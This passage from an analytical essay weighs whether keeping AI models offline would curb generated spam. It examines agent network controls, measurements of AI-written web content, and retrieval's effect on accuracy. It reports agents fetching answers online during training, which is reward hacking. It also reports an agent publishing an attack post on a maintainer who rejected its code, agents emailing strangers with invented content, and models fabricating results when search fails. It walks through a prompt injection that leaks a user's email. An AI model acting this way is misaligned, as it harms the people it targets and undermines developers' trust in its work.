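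OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related check called Safe Url. When it detects that a request would send a third party information the model learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the model to try another way. OpenAI applies this check to pages and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer research tasks.

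Neither check does much to stop an agent from publishing. The shop's product page has a public address, so an agent could open it without triggering a warning. The checks might catch text hidden in an invented address, but a review sent that way would end up in a server log, where no shopper would read it.

### Asking the user before an action

Some products let an agent write to the web but have it ask for approval first. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before it finalized any action that affected the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 91.0 percent of the cases where it should have. The company considered this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

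The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 99.9 percent of high-stakes communications and before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI also added Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email and bank accounts if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

Posting a product review probably counts as an ordinary action. If an agent asked first exactly 91 percent of the time, it would publish about 90 of every 1,000 reviews without asking. The real number should be lower but would not be zero, because this safeguard, unlike a proxy that rejects POST requests, depends on the model recognizing each time that it should stop.

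In Codex, the surrounding software handles more of the decision. Under its usual settings, Codex requires approval before running a command that needs the network. It can also require approval before using a connected app if the tool's own labels mark it as having side effects, and it always does if they mark it as destructive. These app checks depend on the labels being accurate.

Users who tire of approving actions can let a second model make many of these decisions. OpenAI's policy for that reviewer covers data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions. An ordinary blender review, posted at the user's request, doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

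Requiring the user's confirmation works well against mistakes and against instructions planted by a stranger, because the user has a chance to notice that something is wrong. It does little to stop text that the user requested but others don't want, such as a fake review, because the user has every reason to approve it.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI combined several restrictions in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it introduced for organizations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company designed it for a small number of people with unusual security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most users do not need it.

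In this mode ChatGPT can browse only saved pages, and its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what else changes:

- Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyze or retrieve images from the web.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot use the network.
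- Users can still upload their own files and generate images.

To steal a document through ChatGPT, an attacker has to get malicious instructions in front of the model, the model has to follow them, and the document's contents have to reach the attacker. Lockdown Mode tries to block only the last step, so it does not stop prompt injection. The instructions may still reach the model, for example in an uploaded file, and they can still distort its answer.

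OpenAI warns that data could still leave through connected apps or in ways nobody has foreseen. On personal accounts, the mode blocks an app's write actions when they conflict with its protections. In larger workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available.

In its advice to those administrators, OpenAI rates reading through a trusted app as less likely to leak data, because reading has no side effect that an attacker could see. It recommends against any write action whose effects an attacker might see, which includes posting a public review. But OpenAI's concern is that a post might contain stolen information, so the advice doesn't address worthless reviews that contain no secrets.

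A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and the mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. This makes sense for a setting that protects users from attackers, but it would make the setting a poor way to protect a shop from the user.

### Network rules during training

Training normally has no user to approve each site, so the developer has to write the rules in advance. Two technical reports from November 2026 describe how developers do this.

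*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to work in teams of agents across 147 task environments. In some tasks, the agents had to repair real open-source software, and the correct repair was often already online. The researchers removed the solutions from the project histories stored in the sandboxes, but in 24 of one group of 66 sessions, agents then fetched the project or its repair from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

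This is an exception to the idea that harm comes mainly from writing. The agents only needed to read, so a rule limiting them to GET requests would not have helped. The harm was to training, which was rewarding the model for finding an answer instead of working one out. Looking up answers can also greatly inflate test scores. *Arctic-SWE* cites another group's experiment in which blocking both the stored histories and the open network cut one model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

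Zarov and colleagues turned the network off where they could, but some tasks needed network access to install packages or download other models. For these tasks, they wrote rules that could allow or deny a request based on its site, HTTP method, and path (the part of the address after the site's name). The proxy inspects the contents of each encrypted connection to apply the rules, and refuses any request that no rule allows.

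A sandbox may have broad network access while software prepares the task, with a narrower policy taking over before the agent runs its first command. The proxy closes all connections left over from setup so that the agent cannot use them.

The researchers also had to write rules for particular tasks. For example, a public source of packages in the programming language Go had later versions of the projects that agents were supposed to repair, so the proxy blocked those projects before applying the general permission to download Go packages. Zarov and colleagues concluded that "network access is a policy, not a switch". Their experience supports this, though each exception is another rule that the developer has to get right.

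The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a similar system. A component attached to each sandbox forwards only the traffic the policy allows. It can redirect package requests to Reflection's own copies, which reduces the load on outside services, but some traffic still reaches the public internet. A shared service records which sandbox made each request.

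Like the Avalon team, Reflection was worried about reward hacking, but it was also worried about agents harming outside systems through their behavior or the number of requests they send. The second concern is unusual among these designs because it puts people outside the company first. The log also lets Reflection trace an unwanted request to the sandbox that sent it.

### What the controls do about published text

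Developers built most of the product controls to protect the user's own data. OpenAI's guide to internet access for Codex, for instance, warns about prompt injection, stolen code and secrets, malicious or vulnerable software, and material with restrictive licenses. It doesn't mention spam. Some of the same controls limit publishing anyway:

| Control | Main purpose | Effect on publishing text |
|---|---|---|
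| Indexed results or stored pages | Reduce data theft and exposure to new malicious pages | Prevents it through the search tool |
| Read-only requests | Prevent transactions and reduce data theft | Prevents ordinary posts and form submissions |
| Allowlist | Limit data theft, malware and copied solutions | Prevents it on unlisted sites |
| Address checks | Keep private information out of links | Almost none |
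| User confirmation | Catch mistakes and planted instructions | Prevents posts the user doesn't want |
| Lockdown Mode | Prevent data theft | Removes agent mode and restricts apps |

To see how the layers work together, suppose someone asks an agent to research a blender they have never owned and post a five-star review of it. The agent starts with all the ordinary controls on, and the user relaxes one whenever it gets in the way. No single product works exactly like this.

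The agent begins with stored pages. It finds the blender's wattage and several complaints about the lid, which is enough for a convincing review. But the stored price is two months old, so the user switches to live, read-only access and adds the shop to the allowlist. The product page is in the public index, and the agent opens it without a warning.

On the manufacturer's site, the agent finds a hidden instruction to open a link ending in the user's email address, and it tries to do so. The link's URL is not in the index, so the software stops and shows the user what the link would send. The user refuses. In this case, the controls stop the kind of attack they were designed for.

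The agent now writes the review and tries to submit it. The shop is on the allowlist, but the proxy rejects the request because it uses POST. If the user had allowed all methods when adding the shop, the proxy would have let the request through.

The user allows POST requests to the shop. The request gets through this time, but the shop accepts reviews only from customers with an account, and the agent has no password. So the user logs in through the agent's browser. The agent fills in the form and asks whether to publish the review. The user says yes, and the review appears.

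The user had to change the settings several times before it worked. It would have been quicker to copy the draft into the shop's form when the proxy first rejected it.

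## Whether people or models put generated text online

The more spam and slop models post themselves, the more an offline rule would reduce it. ChatGPT's first months are useful evidence because many people suddenly gained access to a fluent model that could not post anything.

### ChatGPT's months without web access

ChatGPT had no internet access for almost four months after its launch in late November 2022. Within a week of the launch, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT. In an article that Techyes (2022) reposted, the moderators explained that the answers were often wrong, but "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, there were thousands of them. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer carefully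 to recognize that it was bad, and the site's volunteers could not keep up. The moderators banned good answers too, because they wanted to reduce the number of ChatGPT answers.

The article on Techyes also mentions an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models do not make text easier to share, and that sharing is what causes harm. Stack Overflow's experience shows that making text easier to write also matters. Posting an answer there had always taken a few seconds, but writing one that looked right took time and some knowledge, which limited how many bad answers people posted. ChatGPT removed that limit by producing plausible answers quickly, even though people still posted them.

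Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers seems to have had some effect. *Unraveling the Impact* compared the site with Reddit before and after the ban and found that Stack Overflow's users changed how they wrote their answers. A site can therefore influence what people post without any change to the model. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, members of a Python programming forum broadly wanted a similar ban but expected it to be difficult to enforce.

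Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that takes submissions from anyone, had the same problem with stories. Its editor, Neil Clarke, bans people who submit plagiarized or machine-written work. Fast Company Middle East reported that he had banned fewer than 25 people a month before October 2022, then 50 in December and just under 120 in January. Quartz reported that he banned more than 500 in February, and that the magazine usually received about 1,100 submissions a month. He closed submissions on February 20. By noon that day, according to a news story reposted on RallyPoint, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month.

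Clarke's *A Concerning Trend* (2023) describes the people who sent him generated stories as wanting to be published without doing the work. They had been sending him plagiarized stories for years, some of them disguised with rewriting software. He noticed that the worst-hit magazines paid well and were always open to submissions, and thought websites promoting "write for money" schemes steered people toward them. So the people, the motive and the submission form all existed before ChatGPT, which gave the senders an endless supply of new stories. Clarke sensibly kept his detection method secret so that spammers could not adapt to it, but this means nobody else can check his counts.

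In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) collected 15.46 million English-language articles that 3,074 news sites had published between January 1, 2022 and May 1, 2023. They trained a classifier on articles by people and by 19 language models, then set it to wrongly flag only about 1 percent of human-written articles as machine-generated. Over that period, the flagged share rose from 0.39 to 2.22 percent on sites that other researchers had labeled unreliable, and from 0.88 to 1.39 percent on mainstream sites.

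The starting figures are no higher than the classifier's own error rate, so they are weak evidence of how much machine-written news existed in early 2022. Hanley and Durumeric got a more informative result by projecting the earlier trend past ChatGPT's launch and measuring how far the real figures departed from it. The share of machine-written articles on unreliable sites jumped by 0.50 percentage points, and by 1.68 points on the least popular of them. Mainstream sites as a whole showed no significant jump, although the least popular ones did. The researchers note that this timing does not prove ChatGPT was the cause. Their classifier also missed more than a third of the articles in a test where ChatGPT had rewritten human originals, so the true increase may have been larger.

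They also searched for phrases that ChatGPT often produces when it cannot do what someone asks, such as "as an AI language model", and found 570 articles containing one. The number published rose from practically none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Some were probably news stories about chatbots, since Forbes and The Register were among the sites with the most. Nobody seems to have read the others before publishing them.

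An offline model was therefore enough to overwhelm a forum's moderators and a magazine's editor. The events of these months don't show how much worse a connected model would have been, because no developer released one to a comparable public at the same time.

They also don't show whether people copied the text by hand or a script posted it. OpenAI's API was already available, and Hanley and Durumeric used it to make 3,516 training articles, giving GPT-3.5 the first ten words of a real news story each time. The owner of a dubious news site could have done the same and had a script upload the results. An unedited error message could come from such a script or from someone pasting in a hurry. The difference hardly matters for judging an offline rule, since both routes stay open when the model has no connection, but it matters a good deal for judging limits on the API.

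### How much of the web is generated

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the largest estimate of generated text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

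Those figures depend on software that detects generated text, which makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a share *p* of pages is generated. The detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *q* of the human-written ones. The share of all pages that it flags, *f*, is then

*f* = *d* × *p* + *q* × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*f* − *q*) / (*d* − *q*).

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, in which the error rates vary with a page's language and, for false alarms, also with its length and type of site. To find *q*, they ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published generated text, and counted every flag as a mistake. It flagged 4.5 percent of pages written only in English and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. To find *d*, they used text known to be machine-written,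 and the detector caught about 72 percent of fully generated English text but only 36 percent in other languages.

The estimated range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for August 2026 is probably too narrow. Much of the machine-written text used to test the detectors came from older models. The second detector, Binoculars, did well on test collections, but in the study's own analysis it was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector.

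Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and main detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, but got a much lower figure. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of the English-language pages they sampled from July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8 percent for English-language pages from August.

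Detector errors explain only a little of this gap. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. With *q* at 1 percent and *d* at 72 percent, the formula corrects Pew's 10 percent to about 13 percent. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about four in ten. Even if Pew's sample included all such pages and none of them was generated, excluding them would raise the corrected figure only to about 22 percent. The two teams also set the detector's threshold differently, which may account for some of the remaining gap. A reasonable estimate of the share of English pages that are generated is between a tenth and a third.

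Both studies include pages older than ChatGPT, and the share is higher among new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples of English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. At the end of that period, a detector classified about 35 percent of new websites as generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, but this match is weaker confirmation than it looks because only 10 to 15 percent of Pew's pages had a date, and these cover more than three years of publishing.

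| Study | Pages | Detector | False alarms | Share generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley and Durumeric | 15.46 million English news articles | Their own classifier | About 1% | 2.22% on unreliable sites and 1.39% on mainstream ones, May 2023 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly samples of new English pages | Pangram v3 | None above 50 words in a small test | About 35% by mid-2025 |
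| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages of any age | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10%, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages with English | 4.5% for Open Pangram on English-only pages, corrected | About 24%, August 2026 |

Visokay and colleagues traced 79 percent of the increase in generated text since December 2021 to obscure sites, those with the fewest important links. These include personal pages and the sites of hair salons and roofing contractors. They found generated text on 29.5 percent of .com pages, compared with about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

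Some sites publish little besides generated text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found at least 49 of these "content farms" in its first count in May 2023, and Poynter reported that some were publishing hundreds of articles a day. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists 3,006 as of March 17, 2026. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled in a year and that 300 to 500 more were appearing each month. Part of the increase may come from better searching, since NewsGuard (2026) now combines its analysts' work with Pangram's detector. Many of the sites exist to earn advertising money. Owners who publish hundreds of articles a day are probably using scripts, but they still make the decision to publish.

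None of these studies can show who posted the text. A detector examines the words on a page, which are the same whether a salon owner pasted them in, a script uploaded them or an agent built the page. The samples also miss much of social media, and most exclude short texts. Visokay and colleagues note that their minimum length rules out individual reviews and comments, which an agent could post in large numbers.

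### Agents that post for themselves

By 2026, some agents had their own accounts. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened that January, lets agents post, comment and vote while people watch. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini to the web. An owner sets up the agent on a private machine and can describe its character and duties in text files.

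*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that Moltbook's most active account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That pace strongly suggests automation, though the researchers did not check that every account belonged to an AI agent.

It is less clear how much of this the agents did on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that they are "not fully autonomous", because their owners' files set their beliefs, topics and posting rules. It also found people running spam campaigns by getting around the site's checks for agents. An owner who tells an agent to promote a cryptocurrency has made the important decision, even if the agent writes every post.

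*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used timing to look for more direct human involvement. An agent that wakes on a schedule tends to post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person posts irregularly. The paper found irregular, humanlike timing in 36.9 percent of authors. It checked this measure against a security breach on January 31, which took the site offline and forced owners to reconnect their agents. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were prompting the agents directly. The posts that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting.

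The timing test probably understates human direction. Someone can write an agent's instructions once and leave it to post on schedule for a month, and the timing data won't show their involvement. But an agent with loose instructions may write things its owner didn't anticipate.

That seems to have happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. He described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's anonymous owner later came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. But the owner's file contained instructions for the agent to have strong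 opinions and not to back down.

The AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents computers, email accounts and broad goals. The project reported that the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over about two weeks in 2025. Most contained errors or inventions, though the agents had also made up most of the addresses. That December, people told the agents to perform acts of kindness, and the agents chose whom to email and what to write. They sent thank-you messages to recipients including the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. The organizers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

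Agents certainly post more now than in 2022, when ChatGPT could not post at all. A single Moltbook account has since made thousands of posts in two weeks. No one knows how fast agents' share of all generated text is growing. Visokay and colleagues found faster growth since early 2025, which coincides with the arrival of consumer agents but also with more users and better models.

### How much less text there would be

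A simple formula gives the share of generated text that would disappear if models went offline:

*R* = (1 − *s*) × *A* / (*H* + *A*)

*H* is the amount of generated text that people and their scripts publish, and *A* is the amount that models post through their own access. The variable *s* is the share of *A* that people would post themselves if the models could not. For example, if models post 10 of every 100 generated texts and people would have posted six of those 10, then *s* is 0.6 and *R* is 4 percent. The formula assumes that people do not otherwise change how much they publish.

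Neither *A* nor *s* has been measured, but the growth figures from Visokay and colleagues give a rough limit on *A* for longer web pages. An average snapshot contains 1.59 billion pages with enough text to test. If 24 percent contain generated text, *H* + *A* is about 380 million pages. Agents that could operate websites were rare before 2025, so this estimate assumes that people and their scripts published all the generated text online by that January. The generated share of the web was about 11 percent at that point and rose by nearly 13 percentage points over the next 19 months.

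If agents had posted that entire increase, they would account for 53 percent of generated pages. This is far too high, because people did not stop publishing in 2025. If people instead kept adding 4.6 points a year, as they had before, and agents were responsible only for the acceleration, agents would account for 23 percent. Even that figure includes every page that came from new users or cheaper scripts. The 1 percent in the last row of the table is an assumption, as are both values of *s*.

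| Pages that agents posted | *A* / (*H* + *A*) | *R* if *s* = 0.5 | *R* if *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All growth since January 2025 | 53% | 26% | 5% |
| Only the acceleration since then | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| One in a hundred (assumed) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for ordinary web pages. Most of the growth came from the kinds of sites that small businesses and individuals run, where owners can paste in generated text. *R* seems most likely to be in the low single digits, which would be too small for readers to notice.

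A fairly small number of owners could make *A* large. Bestvater and colleagues report that 24 percent of US adults, about 65 million people, use chatbots daily. If one in a hundred of them published one generated text a day, that would be 650,000 texts a day. The busiest Moltbook account averaged 426 posts a day. At that pace, 15 accounts would produce about 1 percent of the combined total, and 1,500 would produce about half.

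For those owners, *s* depends on how else they could post the text. Nobody would paste 426 posts a day by hand, but a script could upload them, as operators of bot networks already do. Because OpenClaw runs on an owner's machine and calls the model from there, a developer that cut off its own chatbot's internet access would not disconnect Moltbook's agents.

### Why the number of posts can mislead

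*R* counts every text equally, although most generated pages do little damage individually. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of generated text and the rate of false statements. With only 33 months of data, they could have missed a modest effect. They found that generated pages were more similar to each other and much more cheerful than human-written ones. Three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed that AI was exposing them to more false information.

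Posts also get uneven attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which a tenth of Moltbook's posts received 96.64 percent of the upvotes. Thousands of ignored posts may matter less than one that people read. Moderators are an exception because they have to deal with a bad post whether or not anyone else sees it, so the volume of posts itself harmed Stack Overflow's volunteers.

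To count harm instead of posts, let *h* be the average harm of a text that an agent posts, divided by the average harm of other generated text. The formula becomes

*R*(harm) = (1 − *s*) × *h* × *A* / (*H* + *h* × *A*).

Suppose agents post 1 percent of generated text, but each of their posts does 20 times as much harm on average (*h* = 20). If going offline prevents half of the agents' posts (*s* = 0.5), it cuts the total number of posts by 0.5 percent and the total harm by about 8 percent. These values are assumptions, and *h* could just as well be below 1 if most agents spend their time chatting with each other on Moltbook.

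The value of *s* may also be lower for the worst posts. A user who wants a fake review will post it by hand if necessary, but nobody at the AI Village was going to email Rob Pike, and the blog post criticizing matplotlib might never have appeared if the agent's owner had needed to write or even approve it. Taking a model offline works best against text that no person wanted to publish. A read-only connection would also have stopped those emails and that blog post.

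## Whether web access makes a model's answers better or worse

Even when a model cannot post anything, what it reads changes what it writes, and people may publish the result.

A model may state something false, such as that a blender's motor can safely run for an hour, or it may comply with a harmful request, such as one for a convincing scam. Good information helps prevent false statements, but it can make compliance worse, because an accurate answer to a dangerous question does more harm than a muddled one.

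The source of the information also matters. A model may answer from memory, or its software may retrieve passages from a fixed collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, or search the live web. An offline model can use a fixed collection if the developer stores it alongside the model, so some of the benefits and harms of retrieval do not depend on an internet connection.

### Factual errors with and without browsing

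Nakano and colleagues found that people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. The demonstrators had used the same browser, so the result shows that the model used the web about as well as they did, but it doesn't show how much web access improved the model's answers. WebGPT also sometimes quoted unreliable sources, as did some later products.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which the same models answered the same questions with browsing on and off. The questions came from two public collections. LongFact's questions call for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore's call for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, and other copies of o3 checked them online in batches of ten. The table gives the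 share of claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Questions | GPT-5 thinking, offline | GPT-5 thinking, browsing | o3, offline | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

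Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of the errors. A biography contains many dates, places and job titles that a model may have seen only once or twice in training. Browsing helped much less with broad concepts.

GPT-5 made fewer errors offline than the older o3 made with browsing, on all three sets. This complicates Christiano's trade between intelligence and access, because a developer can get accurate answers from a more capable model, from web access, or from both together.

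The test may somewhat overstate the accuracy of answers written with web access. If a model copies a mistake from a prominent page, the checker may find the same page and mark the claim as true.

Short questions about obscure facts are much harder for an offline model. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, GPT-5 thinking answered 55 percent correctly and 40 percent wrongly without the web. GPT-5 thinking mini and the older o4-mini answered similar shares correctly, 22 and 24 percent, but GPT-5 thinking mini answered 26 percent wrongly, compared with 75 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI had trained the newer model to decline to answer more often when it lacked the information.

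Scholarly references are another weak point for offline models. Human Progress quotes a researcher, Asai, as saying that GPT-5 got 39 percent of its citations wrong without internet access. That was half as many as GPT-4o, but still far too many for someone writing a literature review.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with their built-in search, most recently in August 2026. In the test, 783 questions covered facts from before the models' training ended, and 288 covered things that had changed since, such as who runs a company. The models decided whether to search and could do so up to twice per question.

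| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Recent facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

Search helped with older facts, even though the models could in principle have known them all. Haiku searched on 681 questions about these facts, and searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong. The test favored search, since Kale chose questions whose answers should appear in the first result or two.

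The disadvantage of being offline was clearest on the recent questions, which the models always got wrong when they didn't search. But the built-in search did worse than a simple alternative, in which software sent the question to Google and had the model summarize the top two results and then answer. With this method, all four models scored between 85 and 91 percent. The information was on the web, but models using the built-in search often missed it because they worded the search badly or relied on a poor source.

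Search also made the models overconfident. Kale asked them to rate their confidence in each answer and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Sonnet, the gap grew from 0.08 without search to 0.21 with search. Readers who trust a confident tone are therefore more likely to believe the errors that remain.

Weaker models generally gain more from web access. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search results helped models detect and correct false statements, but that some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

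Part of the gain does not require a live connection. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's small Llama 3.2 model access to Wikipedia, and its average score on questions that Wikipedia covers rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. On a separate set of general web questions, live search raised the score from 3.30 to between 3.59 and 3.68. The two sets of questions differ too much to show that Wikipedia helps more than live search, but a fixed collection does help when it covers the subject.

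A model set up to use search may give worse answers when search is unavailable than a model that never had it. When OpenAI gave models browsing tasks with the tools switched off or returning errors, o3 gave a deceptive answer, for example by making up results, 61 percent of the time, and GPT-5 thinking did so 11 percent of the time. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested having the search tool explain that it could not supply an answer. This cut made-up answers by 84 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. It had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. A developer who disconnects a product should at least check that the model is told it is offline.

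### Chatbots and false news

Live search should help most with news, but news is also where people have the strongest motive to plant falsehoods. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares tests of ten leading chatbots from August 2024 and August 2025. Many of the chatbots gained web search between the two tests. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, while the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

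NewsGuard blames web search for exposing the chatbots to "a polluted online information ecosystem". The chatbots had previously declined to answer some questions, citing the end of their training data, but with search they found Russian propaganda and content farms. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) mentions that companies had also changed the chatbots to answer more prompts, and that both changes made them more useful for some questions.

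The increase is smaller if one counts only the prompts that the chatbots answered. In 2024, they answered 69 percent of prompts and repeated the falsehood on 18 percent of all prompts, so 26 percent of their answers repeated it. In 2025, they answered every prompt, and 35 percent of their answers repeated the falsehood. Had they answered every prompt at the 2024 error rate, the overall rate would have risen from 18 to 26 percent. So about half of the increase came from answering more often and the other half from worse answers, unless the questions they used to decline were unusually hard.

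The remaining responses debunked the false claim, and The Decoder noted that these became more common too. By subtraction, they rose from 51 to 65 percent. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how bad a false answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a false answer is worth −*c*. The 2024 chatbots then score 0.51 − 0.18*c* on average and the 2025 ones 0.65 − 0.35*c*. The older ones score higher if *c* is more than about 0.8. If repeating propaganda does as much harm as debunking it does good, *c* is 1, and the 2024 chatbots did slightly better because they more often gave no answer.

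NewsGuard takes its prompts from a catalog of false claims on controversial or frequently targeted subjects, so a chatbot that answers ordinary news questions reliably could still do badly in its audits. The audits also compare versions of each product a year apart, and search was only one of the changes. Euronews (2025) reported that the French company Mistral's rate was 37 percent in both years. After a separate test by the newspaper Les Echos, Mistral said the problem affected its assistants both with and without search.

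NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, put the rate at just over 28 percent in January 2026. With so few claims, a couple of unusually easy ones could account for much of the fall. NewsGuard repeated the test in May, but its announcement gives no overall rate.

People who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine, which can also lead them to propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, and NPR described the chatbots as doing "surprisingly well" in the headline of *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Such test results can go out of date quickly, because a spokesman for the search engine DuckDuckGo told NPR that the company continuously corrects answers as users flag them.

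The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer more ordinary questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 percent of answers. Major inaccuracies, including outdated information, appeared in 20 percent. Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant.

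In its full report, the EBU found improvement since an earlier BBC study but cautioned that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with the BBC's own. The reviewers worked for organizations with a stake in how assistants use their journalism, which may have made them strict about attribution. A larger limitation is that the study had no offline group, so it shows that assistants with access to the news often get it wrong but doesn't show that they would do better without it. An offline model would be even less likely to describe this morning's events correctly.

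### Why retrieval can make harmful answers more likely

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, found that most of the 11 models it tested were less safe when answering from Wikipedia than when answering from memory. The researchers gave each model 5,592 harmful questions, first with no documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. A separate model judged whether the answers were safe.

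Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with documents than without them. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. The effect varied widely, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe.

Dangerous Wikipedia pages explain only a small part of this. Only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5 percent of the time with those sets and 7.9 percent of the time with the others, which gives

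0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% = 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%.

More than four-fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came from documents that the judges considered safe. In one case, a model used a passage on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added harmful details from memory, even when instructed to use only the documents.

Yu and colleagues compared all three conditions. They tested four small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on two sets of prompts about social bias and two about other harms. The models answered either directly or as agents that could search Wikipedia or the live web. The table averages their published refusal rates across the five models and four sets:

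| Condition | Refusal rate | With added safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 87% | Not tested |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 75% |
| Live web, first agent program | 63% | 72% |
| Live web, second agent program | 64% | 77% |

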